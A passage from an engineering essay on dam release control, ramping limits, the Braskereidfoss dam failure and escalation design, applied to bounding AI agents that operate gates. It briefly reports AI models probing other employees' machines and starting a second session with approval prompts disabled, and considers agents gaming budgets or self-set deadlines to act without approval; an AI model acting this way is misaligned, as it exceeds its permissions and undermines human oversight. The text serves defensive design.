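The reservoir filter needs a counterpart that protects the river below. It has to cap the release, but limiting how fast the release changes is just as important. Suppose the example reservoir has to increase its release from 1,000 to 2,000 m³/s. The gates end up in the same positions whether they take five minutes or five hours, but an angler in the riverbed who could walk away from the slower change may drown in the faster one. A controller that checks only the final position would accept either.

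*La puissance des centrales et barrages hydroélectriques du Rhin franco-allemand*, a web page from the French electricity company EDF, warns that parts of the Rhine can rise a metre in 30 minutes. A sudden surge killed people below Cleveland Dam in Canada in 2020.

### Warning releases and ramping schedules

Dams on the Rhône may open on any day and in any weather, sometimes several times a day. According to the safety notice *PRUDENCE ET SECURITE AU BORD DU RHONE* (2023), the operator first raises the flow in steps, called a warning release, to alert anyone in the old riverbed. The rising water can alert people who never saw the signs, but the first steps have to be small enough and last long enough for them to walk away safely.

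*Reclamation Increasing Releases into Lower American River for Inflow Management* (Maven's Notebook, 2017), posted on a Friday in March, carried the US Bureau of Reclamation's schedule for raising the American River in California. The release below Nimbus Dam would rise in steps from 5,000 to 15,000 cubic feet per second between 8 am on Monday and 10 am on Tuesday. The increase of 283 m³/s over 26 hours averages about 11 m³/s per hour. The bureau told people along the river to expect higher water and warned that it might adjust the plan at short notice.

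A ramping rule makes this kind of restraint permanent. It is a rate limit, a cap on how quickly an output such as the release may change. The manual for Folsom Dam, just upstream of Nimbus, has separate, adjacent sections on the rate of release change and on departures from normal regulation (USACE, 1987).

### Two surges on the Rhine

In 2013, an operator on the Rhine tested a new controller that opened the dam gates without an adequate limit of this kind. The river was fluctuating around the full capacity of the canal beside it, so a small increase in flow was enough to open the gates. According to ARIA, the first surge, of 600 m³/s, came at 11:45 am and raised the water below the dam by 1.75 m. BARPI reports that the outflow at the dam increased sevenfold. If that figure describes the first surge, the old river had been carrying only about 100 m³/s.

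The gates closed at 12:40 pm, and the test continued. Staff were monitoring the new controller, but the test criteria covered only the water level above the dam, so the first surge may have looked like a success.

The second surge, of 470 m³/s, came at 3:23 pm. It raised the water by 1.46 m and cut off the three people who had just reached the island. After one of them raised the alarm, French and German rescuers searched with helicopters and divers and found the other two on the French bank at 5 pm.

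The operator then put the old controller back. It ran the same gates on the same river, but its releases varied much less. In its own analysis, the operator attributed the difference to how the organisation had chosen the new controller's settings.

The two surges provide enough data for a rough ramping rule at that spot. The first raised the water by 2.9 mm for every extra cubic metre per second, and the second by 3.1 mm. To keep the river from rising faster than 30 cm an hour, the operator could increase the release by at most about 100 m³/s per hour. At that rate, the first surge would have taken six hours to build up. The limit would be looser on a wide river and much stricter in a narrow gorge, so operators can't copy it from one dam to another.

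### The cost of opening slowly

A slow ramp uses up space in the reservoir. In the rising flood, the example reservoir takes in 2,000 m³/s, releases 1,000 and has 2 m left. While the release climbs steadily towards 2,000 m³/s, the surplus shrinks from 1,000 to zero, so it averages half its starting value. The total rise is

rise = (I − Q)² / (2 · A · r)

where I is the inflow, Q the release at the start, A the surface area and r the rate at which the release grows.

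| Permitted increase, m³/s per hour | Time to match the inflow | Rise of the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 hours | 0.36 m |
| 200 | 5 hours | 0.9 m |
| 100 | 10 hours | 1.8 m |
| 90 | 11 hours | 2 m, exactly at the limit |
| 50 | Too late | Passes the limit after 6.7 hours |

The minimum rate at which the release must grow rises with the square of the gap between inflow and release, so it is much higher in a bigger flood. In the large flood from the earlier table, 2,500 m³/s comes in, 1,000 m³/s goes out and only 0.5 m is left below the limit, so the release has to grow by at least 810 m³/s per hour. If it grew by only 100 m³/s per hour, the water would reach the limit after 57 minutes, less than two minutes later than if the gates had not moved.

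Delay has a similar effect. In the rising flood, a cap of 100 m³/s per hour works only if the gates start to move within 33 minutes, and waiting for a person to approve the first step can easily take longer. An early warning release has a much smaller effect. If the operator increases the outflow by 50 m³/s, holds it there for half an hour and then raises it by 200 m³/s per hour, the reservoir ends up only 8 cm higher than it would have without the pause.

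At the French dam that lost its 48-volt supply in 2014, the plant had stopped, so the slow backup controller had to handle the river's whole flow. Water ran over the gates but stayed below the highest permitted level, and the margin was enough to last until a technician arrived. ARIA records a milder case at another French dam, where a turbine stopped and the reservoir stood 22 cm above its normal level for 37 minutes. The dam made a warning release into the river, the automatic gates brought the level back down, and nobody was harmed.

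EDF has tried to guard against both errors in a new backup controller for Marckolsheim, a dam on the Rhine. Bouillet (2024), in *Mise en place d'un automatisme de sauvegarde programmable au barrage de Marckolsheim*, explains that EDF does not install a backup at every dam because the backup can itself open gates when nobody wants it to. An unwanted opening at Marckolsheim would be dangerous because each of the dam's five bays can pass 1,200 m³/s, more than the Rhine's average flow there.

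Simpler backups lose time by sending opening orders to every bay in turn, including stuck ones. The new controller skips stuck bays, and it can also work towards a set flow instead of opening gates in fixed steps, and ease off once the water has stopped rising. When Bouillet wrote, the controller was reading its sensors but could not yet move the gates, and EDF was still studying how to use the technology to control the flow downstream.

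### When two limits conflict

ICOLD wants automated dams to stay safe in extreme events without endangering lives and property downstream, but during part of a flood it can be impossible to do both.

In the rising flood, the filter derived earlier requires an immediate release of at least 1,074 m³/s. This minimum then grows as the water rises, at first by about 154 m³/s per hour (the remaining surplus of 926 m³/s divided by the filter's six hours). If a ramping rule allows an increase of only 100 m³/s per hour, the controller has to break either that rule or the filter's minimum.

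If the controller keeps to the ramping rule, the release stays below the filter's minimum for about nine hours, by as much as 207 m³/s, but the reservoir still peaks 20 cm below the limit. If the controller follows the filter instead, the river downstream at first rises about 50% faster than the rule allows. Either choice is tolerable in this flood, but in the large flood, keeping to the ramping rule would put the dam at risk.

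Slowing the filter from six hours to 7.5 can remove the conflict, because the minimum release then grows by just under 100 m³/s per hour, which the ramping rule permits. But the minimum would already be about 1,260 m³/s at the start, so the operator would have had to begin raising the release some hours earlier.

If it is too late for that, the controller needs an order of priority. In a flood, the dam's limit normally has to come first, because a dam failure would also drown the people the ramping rule protects. When the filter intervenes, the controller can still use the formula for the rise to find the slowest ramp that leaves some reserve, rather than drop the ramping rule altogether. To keep half a metre free in the rising flood, it needs a ramp of 120 m³/s per hour, so it exceeds the cap by 20 m³/s per hour and sounds the sirens. On a dry day with 2 m to spare, the dam is in no danger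 and the ramping rule should hold without exception.

Someone has to settle this order of priority before a flood, and it should not be the programmer alone. On the Rhine, the people who chose the settings in effect ranked the upstream water level above the safety of everyone in the riverbed, apparently without realising it. The people at risk downstream are not in the control room, so a public authority has to represent them.

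In France, operating orders are in effect contracts between the state and EDF, according to IRMa Grenoble, an institute that informs the public about major hazards. Changes to these operating conditions introduced the progressive warning releases. IRMa Grenoble says that in a flood, EDF must also never let the peak release exceed the peak inflow or let the reservoir pass its maximum level. The first rule limits how far the gates may open but not how fast, so a release can stay below the flood's natural peak and still reach people much more suddenly than the flood would have.

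At Folsom Dam, the priority changes with the size of the flood, and the agencies agreed on the change in advance. *Folsom Dam Water Control Manual Update* (2019) lists the objectives that the new rules must meet. In a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, the dam must release no more than 115,000 cubic feet per second (about 3,260 m³/s). This criterion comes from the Sacramento area's flood control agency and supports the accreditation of levees downstream. In the largest flood that engineers consider possible, the dam must keep at least 3 ft of freeboard to meet the Bureau of Reclamation's safety constraints, and the objective sets no figure for the release.

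An AI agent could calculate the slowest safe ramp as well as any controller. But if it is also allowed to decide whose safety comes first, a misread report or a planted message could lead it to reverse those priorities during a flood.

### Action budgets

Agents need these limits more than human operators do, because agents can send commands faster than staff can keep track of them. Suppose an agent at the example reservoir may raise the release by at most 50 m³/s per command. The language-model agent in Vyas and Mercangöz's heater trial took 34 seconds per decision on average. At that pace, the reservoir agent could send about 105 commands an hour, totaling more than 5,000 m³/s, twice the gates' capacity. A cap on the number of commands is not enough by itself either, since one command could open every gate. The designer also has to cap the total change over a period, for example at 200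 m³/s an hour.

This total is an action budget, and it should cover the previous 60 minutes rather than reset on the hour. If it resets on the hour, the agent can use one allowance at 9:59 and the next at 10:01, adding 400 m³/s to the river almost at once. The budget should also add up the increases without subtracting the decreases. Otherwise, an agent could repeatedly open and close a gate by the same amount, sending one wave after another down the river while its net change stayed at zero.

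An agent that has spent the hour making small adjustments to save water may have no budget left when a flood arrives. The filter's interventions should therefore go through even when the budget has run out, in the order of priority that people have set.

Separate budgets for several agents add up. If five agents each control one gate and may each increase the flow by 100 m³/s per hour, together they can add 500. They may well all act in the same minute, because all five receive the same rain forecast. Giving each agent 20 m³/s keeps the total at 100, but if one gate sticks, a fifth of the allowance goes unused just when the dam is short of capacity. A shared budget avoids this if a single program deducts each request before it considers the next. Otherwise two agents can both claim the last 50 m³/s.

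The budget must also be attached to the gate, not to the agent's login or session. In July 2026 OpenAI described some unwanted actions by long-running models inside the company. In one case, a model found that a computing resource had disappeared and explored other machines, including some belonging to other employees, which it failed to enter. In another, a model started a second session of OpenAI's coding agent to reach a command-line tool, using an unnecessary setting that turns off approval prompts. OpenAI judged these incidents to be of low severity, but at a dam, a budget attached to the session would have reset when the model started the second one.

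### How quickly people can stop an agent

The size of a safe budget depends on how long it takes to stop the agent. Let m be the margin, meaning how far things can change before someone gets hurt, and let v be the fastest rate at which the agent can use it up. While people detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent, it can use up v multiplied by the total time. To keep that within the margin,

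v ≤ m / (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Each time should be the longest that designers expect, because an average would leave many errors uncaught.

OpenAI has published figures for all three times, but for research computers, not machinery. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop its job. Each time a job requests output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) attributes the delay to stored permissions that take time to expire, and adds that OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop.

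Detecting a problem and deciding what to do take much longer than the 35-second halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring picked up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the halt accounts for about 1% of the total time.

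Suppose that on the dry day, the river below the example reservoir can take an extra 100 m³/s before the bathers are in danger. The rule then gives these limits for an agent that starts to open the gates by mistake:

| Time allowed for | Total | Fastest safe increase |
|---|---|---|
| The halt alone | 35 seconds | 10,300 m³/s per hour |
| Alert, decision and halt | 60 minutes 35 seconds | 99 m³/s per hour |
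| An error that goes unnoticed for four hours, as at Lake Risevatnet | 4 hours | 25 m³/s per hour |

A designer who counted only the 35 seconds would let the agent open every gate in 14 minutes. The hour in the second row is probably too long for the current system because, as 凤凰网 reports, the monitors can now pause a risky job without waiting for staff. At a dam, a flow meter with an automatic trip would shorten that time much further and let the agent safely work faster. Spending on detection can therefore recover some of the speed lost to the rule.

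Stopping a model's output does not necessarily stop the actions the model has started. The agent at the Advanced Light Source wrote a program that moved magnets through a series of positions and paused for five seconds at each. A program like that could take up to seven more steps within 35 seconds and continue afterwards, because it no longer needs the model. The stopping time at a dam therefore lasts until the hoist has stopped, which may require a separate signal to the motor. OpenAI's system also blocks all output from the jobs it covers if the system itself fails. That is a sensible default for research, but a failure during a flood would cut off a dam's agent, and the local controller would need a fallback plan.

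Stopping the hoist may not be enough, because the river keeps flowing. If an agent closes every gate during the rising flood, the reservoir rises 0.72 m an hour. If staff then need an hour to notice and decide what to do, and the gates need half an hour to open fully, the water peaks about 0.86 m above where it started. That is safe if the reservoir started 2 m below its limit, but if it started only half a metre below, the water would pass the limit after 42 minutes, before staff had decided what to do. For errors like this, the time in the rule has to cover recovering as well as stopping.

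EDF makes a similar comparison for its dams in what Bouillet calls an autonomy study. Engineers assume how fast the flood grows and how long staff take to arrive, then work through failures such as a dead main controller, stuck gates or an alarm that never reaches anyone. If the reservoir could reach a dangerous level before the staff get there, the dam needs a backup that acts without them.

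## Handing a decision to people in time

Braskereidfoss, a dam on the river Glomma in southeastern Norway, had no such backup for its main gates. Early on 9 August 2023, the water rose behind three floodgates in good working order, but nobody opened them, and the river broke through the dam that afternoon.

The weak point was escalation, passing a decision to a person when the automatic system should not or cannot make it. Alarms reached the control room, but the people there were too busy to notice them. The owner hired DNV, a risk consultancy, to find out why, and DNV's findings are in Hafslund Eco's *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023).

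### The night at Braskereidfoss

The dam serves a hydroelectric station with no permanent staff. Operators at a control centre in Lillehammer run the station remotely, along with many other plants. They send commands to move the three floodgates, while a smaller bottom gate adjusts automatically to keep the water near its highest permitted level, 163.20 m above sea level. At that level the dam's gates can release about 2,600 m³/s.

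During Storm Hans, the flow in the Glomma rose by 150 m³/s per hour, compared with at most 80 in a typical spring flood. The operators opened the floodgates in stages through the evening. At about 23:00, two maintenance workers arrived on a round of three plants. They used local control to open a small timber gate, which lowered the water slightly, and put the bottom gate back on automatic. Then they phoned the control centre and drove on. After the call, both sides believed that the dam was under control, though one operator may have thought that somebody was staying there.

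| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:55 | The control centre sends its last gate command of the night |
| 00:13 | An operator blocks alerts about the flow through the bottom gate until 07:00 |
| 00:40 | The workers leave, and the bottom gate reaches full opening |
| 02:01 to 02:18 | Five water-level alerts, a "water level abnormal" alarm and two turbine alarms arrive |
| about 05:20 | Water overflows the level instrument, and its reading stops rising |
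| about 05:30 | Water starts to enter the rooms that house the floodgate motors |
| 06:17 | Flooding in the station shuts down a turbine |
| 06:18 | The control centre calls staff out |
| 06:45 | Staff arrive and find the motor rooms under water |
| 06:51 | The control centre sends its next gate command |
| 16:30 | The embankment fails |

One floodgate still responded that morning and rose about 40 cm before it stopped. Water began to run over the embankment at about 11:15 and washed part of it away five hours later, but nobody was hurt.

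The operators had about three and a half hours between the first water-level alerts and the flooding of the motors. In that time the water rose 1.8 m. The floodgates were less than a quarter open, and even at six in the morning the river carried only about 1,900 m³/s, so a few commands would probably have saved the dam.

At 00:13 the operator blocked the flow alerts, while the level alerts still came through. Almost 20 flow alerts had arrived shortly before, so it was understandable to silence them. But they also showed that the bottom gate was near its maximum and that someone would soon have to open the floodgates further. If the block had expired after half an hour, the operators would have had another chance to see this.

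DNV found that no gate had failed to open automatically. Only the bottom gate was on automatic control, and it opened fully. The floodgates needed a command to open and had not received one, and they and their communications worked until the water reached them. An early press report, *Dam in Norway partially bursts after days of heavy rain, flooding* (Olsen, 2023), had cited the chair of the owner's board as saying that gates failed to open automatically as they should.

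### One operator behind every alarm

DNV concluded that the only barrier against a flood overtopping Braskereidfoss was opening the floodgates, which depended on one action by an operator in Lillehammer. The dam had several level measurements, several kinds of alert and an emergency generator, but no automatic system would open a floodgate if the operator did nothing. An overloaded control room was therefore a common-cause failure, in the sense used earlier for sensors, because it made every alarm ineffective at once.

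Until 2004 or 2005, the plant's alarms also went to an officer on call at home, first by pager and later by text message. The company ended this arrangement when it began to staff the control centre around the clock. The change put someone on watch all night but removed an independent way to alert people who could drive to the dam. None of the company's risk assessments that DNV received covered the possibility that the control centre might not respond.

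On the night of the flood, 10 to 15 plants sent alarms in a typical hour. Between 02:00 and 02:30, as the level alerts arrived from Braskereidfoss, the operators handled seven phone calls totalling about 17 minutes. They did not keep that dam on screen. Alarms also set off a sound and flashing lights on the ceiling, but these ran almost continuously, so they could no longer draw attention to a particular alarm.

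The operators were probably tired too. They worked 16-hour shifts with eight hours off, and one of them worked through both nights of the storm. Employees had favoured this schedule, and the 2008 agreement behind it assumed that nights would be quiet enough for rest. DNV assumes that fatigue affected the operators' performance but has no direct measure of it.

The alarms were also hard to interpret. The level alerts appeared in white, like every other limit the control centre had set for itself. The yellow alarm read "water level abnormal", without indicating whether the water was high or low, and had already turned on and cleared several times that night. Until an upgrade in 2017, the equivalent alarm had read "water level high", and DNV found no reason for the change.

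Another alarm, for a critically high level, was set at 165.00 m, the height at which water flows into the motor rooms, but the operators expected it to sound soon after the water passed 163.25 m. Anyone who relied on it could have taken its silence to mean the dam was fine.

DNV rejects "human error" as an explanation, because the system gave tired people a task they were likely to miss and had no backup for when they did. It recommends sending critical alerts directly to field staff as well, and installing an automatic emergency regulator that opens the floodgates if the control centre has not acted. Multiconsult, the engineering firm that worked with DNV, suggests that the gates start to open when the water is about 15 cm above its permitted level and open further as it rises. At the rate the water was recorded rising that night, the regulator would have started opening the gates at about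 02:20, three hours before the motors flooded.

However, Multiconsult advises against adding this to the existing hoists. Each floodgate hangs from two chains that must pull evenly, and frequent automatic movements would wear the chains until the gate could jam. The firm wants hydraulic cylinders installed first. Its objection seems to apply more to a system that adjusts the gates in every flood than to one that moves them only as a last resort.

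### Five parts of an escalation

To work, an escalation needs a trigger, a clear message, a deadline, a second recipient and an action to take if nobody answers. The example reservoir can show how these fit together during a rising flood, when 2,000 m³/s flows in, 1,000 m³/s flows out and the water is 2 m below its limit.

The automatic system should hand a decision to people while they still have time to choose. A fixed water level is a poor trigger by itself, because 2 m of room may last for days or for five hours. Two better triggers are the time left before the water reaches its limit at the present gate settings, and the point at which the automatic system runs out of capacity. At Braskereidfoss the second would have gone off by about 00:40, when the bottom gate was fully open, more than an hour before the water passed its permitted level.

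Somebody also has to watch for the trigger. Hafslund Eco's instructions called for staff at the dam once the river reached 1,800 m³/s. The river carried about 1,600 m³/s when the workers left and passed 1,800 during the night, but nobody sent them back.

The message should give the operator enough information to decide without opening another screen, and "Water level abnormal" gives too little for that. For the example reservoir, the message could state that the water is 2 m below the limit, is rising 0.36 m an hour, and will reach the limit in 5.6 hours, and that two independent sensors agree. It should also include a proposed release schedule, the expected effect on the river downstream, and the time at which the gates will start to move if nobody responds.

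The deadline depends on how quickly the remaining space fills. Each hour of delay uses 0.36 m of it, so the gates then have to open faster. The table shows the slowest steady increase in release that still works after each delay, calculated with the earlier ramp formula.

| Delay | Space left | Slowest ramp that stays within the limit | Slowest ramp that keeps 0.5 m free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | 90 m³/s per hour | 120 m³/s per hour |
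| 30 minutes | 1.82 m | 99 | 136 |
| 1 hour | 1.64 m | 110 | 158 |
| 2 hours | 1.28 m | 141 | 231 |
| 3 hours | 0.92 m | 196 | 429 |
| 4 hours | 0.56 m | 321 | 3,000 |

A three-hour wait uses 1.08 m of the 2 m and more than doubles the slowest acceptable ramp, from 90 to about 196 m³/s per hour. The faster ramp gives people beside the river less time to leave.

As shown earlier, a ramping rule of 100 m³/s per hour leaves about half an hour before the gates must start to move. The first operator might get 15 minutes and the second another 15, after which the local controller starts the ramp. That schedule leaves almost no spare room at the top of the reservoir. If the agent asks when 2.5 m is left instead of 2 m, the same deadline and ramp leave half a metre free. At this rate of rise, that means asking about 80 minutes earlier. Asking early is worth some unnecessary requests, but only while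 they are few enough for people to read.

The countdown should stop only when the operator makes a decision or requests more time. Acknowledging the message should not be enough, because people silence alarms to get rid of the noise, as happened at 00:13, and may then forget them. If the operator requests more time, the system should set a new deadline and show how much faster the gates will have to open.

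An engineer on call at home is a better second recipient than another person at the same busy desk, provided that only urgent requests reach the engineer's phone. The engineer must also have the access needed to act. When staff reached Braskereidfoss at 06:45, a computer in the newer station building could still send commands to the floodgates, but the staff could not get into that building's control room until employees of the local grid company brought keys at 07:16.

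If the second deadline passes too, the controller carries out a plan that people approved in advance, like the one described earlier for a lost connection. It first checks that its own sensor shows the water rising, then sounds the sirens and starts with a small warning release. Staff who respond late can still stop or change the ramp.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

These deadlines work only if somebody is free to answer. Suppose two operators handle requests from many plants, and each request takes one of them five minutes, so together they can clear 24 an hour. If 30 an hour arrive, the backlog grows by six every hour until requests slow down. After one hour, a new request waits about 15 minutes, so the first operator's deadline passes before anyone has opened it. After three hours, the backlog is 18 requests and the wait is 45 minutes.

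Waits become long well before the operators reach full capacity, because requests come in bunches. If they arrive at random and the handling times vary widely around their average, a standard formula for two people who share a queue is

average wait = s · u² / (1 − u²)

where s is the average handling time and u the share of the operators' capacity in use. At 12 requests an hour, u is 0.5 and the average wait is under two minutes. At 20 an hour it is 11 minutes, and at 23 an hour it is 56. A control room that looks generously staffed on an ordinary night can therefore fail when the number of requests merely doubles.

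A third operator would raise the capacity to 36 requests an hour, but the three would still need three hours to clear a backlog of 18 if requests kept arriving at the same rate. Sorting requests by the time left before their deadline, instead of by order of arrival, also helps. Neither measure helps much when one event makes every plant send a request at once. In that case it helps more to find the shared cause and answer all the requests together.

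### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

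In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours after the lights went out at about noon. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive much faster than usual and overloaded the system. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself, and some stops had other causes, such as congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

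The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so waiting cars were the exception. Still, SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The phone line that Waymo kept for emergency services also jammed, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED. The same power cut had overloaded both that line and the remote workers. A California law gave companies until July 2026 to start connecting calls from emergency services to a person within 30 seconds.

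Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. What the cars did while they waited also mattered. Stopping is a tolerable default for one car that will soon get an answer, but not for many cars waiting in traffic lanes during an emergency. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has long wanted the industry's standard to define the minimum for a sufficiently safe state.

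Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. Its staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out and send that information to the cars, so one decision can now replace hundreds of requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that cars in such a region no longer need to ask at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

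Sending one instruction to all the cars in a region is a better remedy than extra staff alone. Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country in March 2026, and no plausible number of additional workers could answer every car at once. But a mistaken instruction to a region would affect every car there, so it needs more care than an instruction to one car. Dam operators could do the same by approving one release plan for a whole river instead of answering each dam's agent separately.

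### How people supervise agents

A quick answer does little good if the person approves whatever appears on the screen. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, which ask a programmer for permission before running commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline over the session.

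These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company used them to justify replacing most manual approvals with the classifier. Testers may also be less careful than an engineer responsible for a real dam. Still, the decline within a session is hard to dismiss, and it resembles what happened that night at Braskereidfoss, where the important alerts followed many unimportant ones. At these rates, adding a human approver behind the classifier would only reduce the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11% to 9.5%, assuming the two made independent mistakes.

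People seem to pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they review a single request. Hyrax reports that the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections may have been about taste rather than danger, in which case the gap overstates how well people catch hazards. Even so, an operator is more likely to think about one release schedule for the night than about 20 requests to raise the release by 50 m³/s. The local controller can enforce the approved schedule and alert the operator only if the agent proposes to depart from it.

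Experienced users also supervise differently. According to Blockchain News, an Anthropic study of how much autonomy people give the coding agent found that new users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They appear to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

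This may be because experienced users supervise better, or because they give the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often. The interruption rate alone isn't enough to tell which. For a spillway, watching works only if the gates keep to the speed limit derived earlier and someone is there to watch. Nobody was watching at Braskereidfoss.

### Naming who is responsible

The two maintenance workers and the control centre staff each had a reason to leave the problem to the other. The workers left the dam believing that the control centre was monitoring the water level. The control centre staff believed that the dam was under control, and one operator may have thought the workers were still there.

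If several AI agents watch the same reservoir, and any of them may act on a warning but none has to, each could leave it to the others. It would be better to give each open request one named owner. Suppose three agents handle the forecast, the gates and the power station, with the gate agent as the named lead. If the forecasting agent sees a flood coming, it should stay responsible for the request until the gate agent accepts the warning. Posting the warning where all three can read it is not enough. People need the same rule. When an alert goes to five phones at once, all five people can end up waiting for someone else to answer, so the system should call one person first and, if nobody has answered by the deadline, call the next. When a crew leaves a dam, the control centre should confirm explicitly that it is now watching the water and that the site is empty.

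A named lead is also a single point of failure. If the lead agent crashes or misreads the warning, the others may do nothing because it is no longer their responsibility. The deadline guards against this if the clock runs outside the agents and the next recipient is a person.

### Acting when nobody answers

An operator who doesn't respond may have looked at the water and decided to wait, or may never have seen the message. In a rising flood, the effect on the reservoir is the same either way, which is the main argument for letting a controller act when the deadline passes.

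Adding more recipients does not remove the need for this. If two people each miss one urgent request in 50 and their failures are independent, they will both miss the same request once in 2,500. But a storm that overwhelms one person often overwhelms the other. If the second person misses half of the requests the first misses, both miss one request in 100, which is ten times the failure rate that Lewin and colleagues suggest for a standby system.

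The argument against automatic action is that the regulator may be wrong when nobody is there to correct it. A false water-level reading could send a surge down the river while the operator sleeps. When the Norwegian authorities reclassified Braskereidfoss in 2019, one consideration was that a dam failure would release a flow comparable to the initial flow when the floodgates open. A regulator that opened all three gates by mistake could therefore endanger people much as a failure would. This risk is a reason to have the regulator open the gates in steps and to require a second sensor, as Multiconsult's gradual scheme partly does. It is a weaker reason to have no regulator, since people downstream would face a similar flow if the dam broke.

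Operators might also come to rely on the automatic action. If the gates always open sensibly at the deadline, answering the message starts to seem unnecessary, and operators lose the habit of judging the river themselves. The owner can limit this by investigating every expired request as a failure, even if the river stayed at a safe level. A high rate of expired requests would show that the control room is overloaded before a flood occurs.

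The right action when a request expires unanswered also depends on what the agent asked for. If it asked to release extra water to generate more electricity, waiting does no harm, and the request should lapse. If it asked to open a gate that a maintenance crew has locked, the gate should stay locked regardless of the deadline, and the controller should use the other gates. The controller should move a gate without an answer only when delay increases the danger.

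Automatic expiry also creates a way to misuse the system. An agent that could set its own deadlines could send a request at three in the morning, allow two minutes for an answer and then act without approval. An intruder could get the same result by sending so many requests that the operators missed the important one. The dam's owner therefore has to set the deadlines in advance, along with the actions that follow when they pass, and keep both outside the agent's control.

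## Errors of judgment when the readings are correct

An operator who answers a request in time can still make the wrong decision, even when every instrument works. Dam owners try to reduce such errors by writing many decisions into an operating manual before a flood.

### What a manual settles in advance

A manual usually sets a target reservoir level, which often changes with the season. Engineers draw it as a rule curve, a graph of the highest level allowed on each date outside a flood. The curve drops before the wet season to leave space for floods and rises afterwards so the owner can store water for the dry months.

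*Flood control of reservoir systems* (Koo, Moradvandi and colleagues, 2025) describes three target levels at the Daecheong reservoir in South Korea. The lowest secures the water supply, the middle one keeps room for floods, and the highest protects the dam. Operators have tended to be more cautious than these targets require. One flood near the end of the wet season began with the water at 72.2 m above sea level, almost 4 m below the target range, because operators wanted room for an unexpectedly large inflow. The low level put the water supply at greater risk.

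The manual links releases during a flood to the water level and inflow. It also has to define how much the operator may decide.

### What a forecast error costs

If the rules depend only on the current water level, operators can't respond until the rain has reached the reservoir. A forecast lets them make room earlier, but they may release water for a flood that never comes.

Suppose the example reservoir takes in and releases 1,000 m³/s and has 2 m left below its limit. According to the forecast, the inflow will jump to 3,500 m³/s in ten hours and stay there for eight hours. The gates can release 2,500 m³/s at most, so the flood will raise the water by

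(3,500 − 2,500) m³/s × 8 hours / 10 km² = 2.88 m

The operator first has to make another 0.88 m of room by releasing 244 m³/s more than the inflow for ten hours. The table shows how much room the operator would need if the flood were 10% smaller or larger.

| Inflow for eight hours | Rise with all gates open | Extra room needed | Extra release for ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,150 m³/s | 1.87 m | None | None |
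| 3,500 m³/s | 2.88 m | 0.88 m | 244 m³/s |
| 3,850 m³/s | 3.89 m | 1.89 m | 524 m³/s |

The reservoir has to hold only the part of the flood that exceeds the gates' capacity, so 10% more inflow can more than double the storage needed. If the operator prepares for 3,500 m³/s and 3,850 arrives, the water rises 1 m above the limit. If 3,150 arrives, the early release was unnecessary, but the flood refills the reservoir and the owner loses little. The owner loses more if the storm misses the catchment, because the 8.8 million m³ of water released early is not replaced. The river has also run about a quarter higher than it needed to.

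Forecasts usually improve as the storm approaches, so the operator has a reason to wait. But waiting until two hours before the flood raises the extra release needed from 244 m³/s to 1,222 m³/s. With less than about 1 hour 40 minutes left, even fully opening the gates cannot make enough room.

A simple rule balances the two errors. Let p be the chance that the flood comes, C the cost of an unnecessary early release, and L the extra damage if the flood comes and nobody has prepared. Releasing early is worthwhile when

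p > C / (C + L)

If a flood would do more than 19 times as much damage as the release would cost, the operator should release water even when the chance of a flood is only 5%. But no flood follows in 19 out of 20 such cases, so the decision usually looks like a mistake.

### Wivenhoe Dam's four strategies

In January 2011, engineers at Wivenhoe Dam, on Australia's Brisbane River, had to decide how to release water during the dam's first major flood. Their manual contained four release strategies, which the engineering case study *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)* describes in detail.

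| Strategy | Reservoir level | Highest release | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 m | 1,900 m³/s | Keep rural bridges open |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | 3,500 m³/s, or the river's natural peak if lower | Move from protecting rural areas to protecting towns |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | 4,000 m³/s | Keep urban areas from flooding |
| W4 | Expected to pass 74 m | No limit | Protect the dam |

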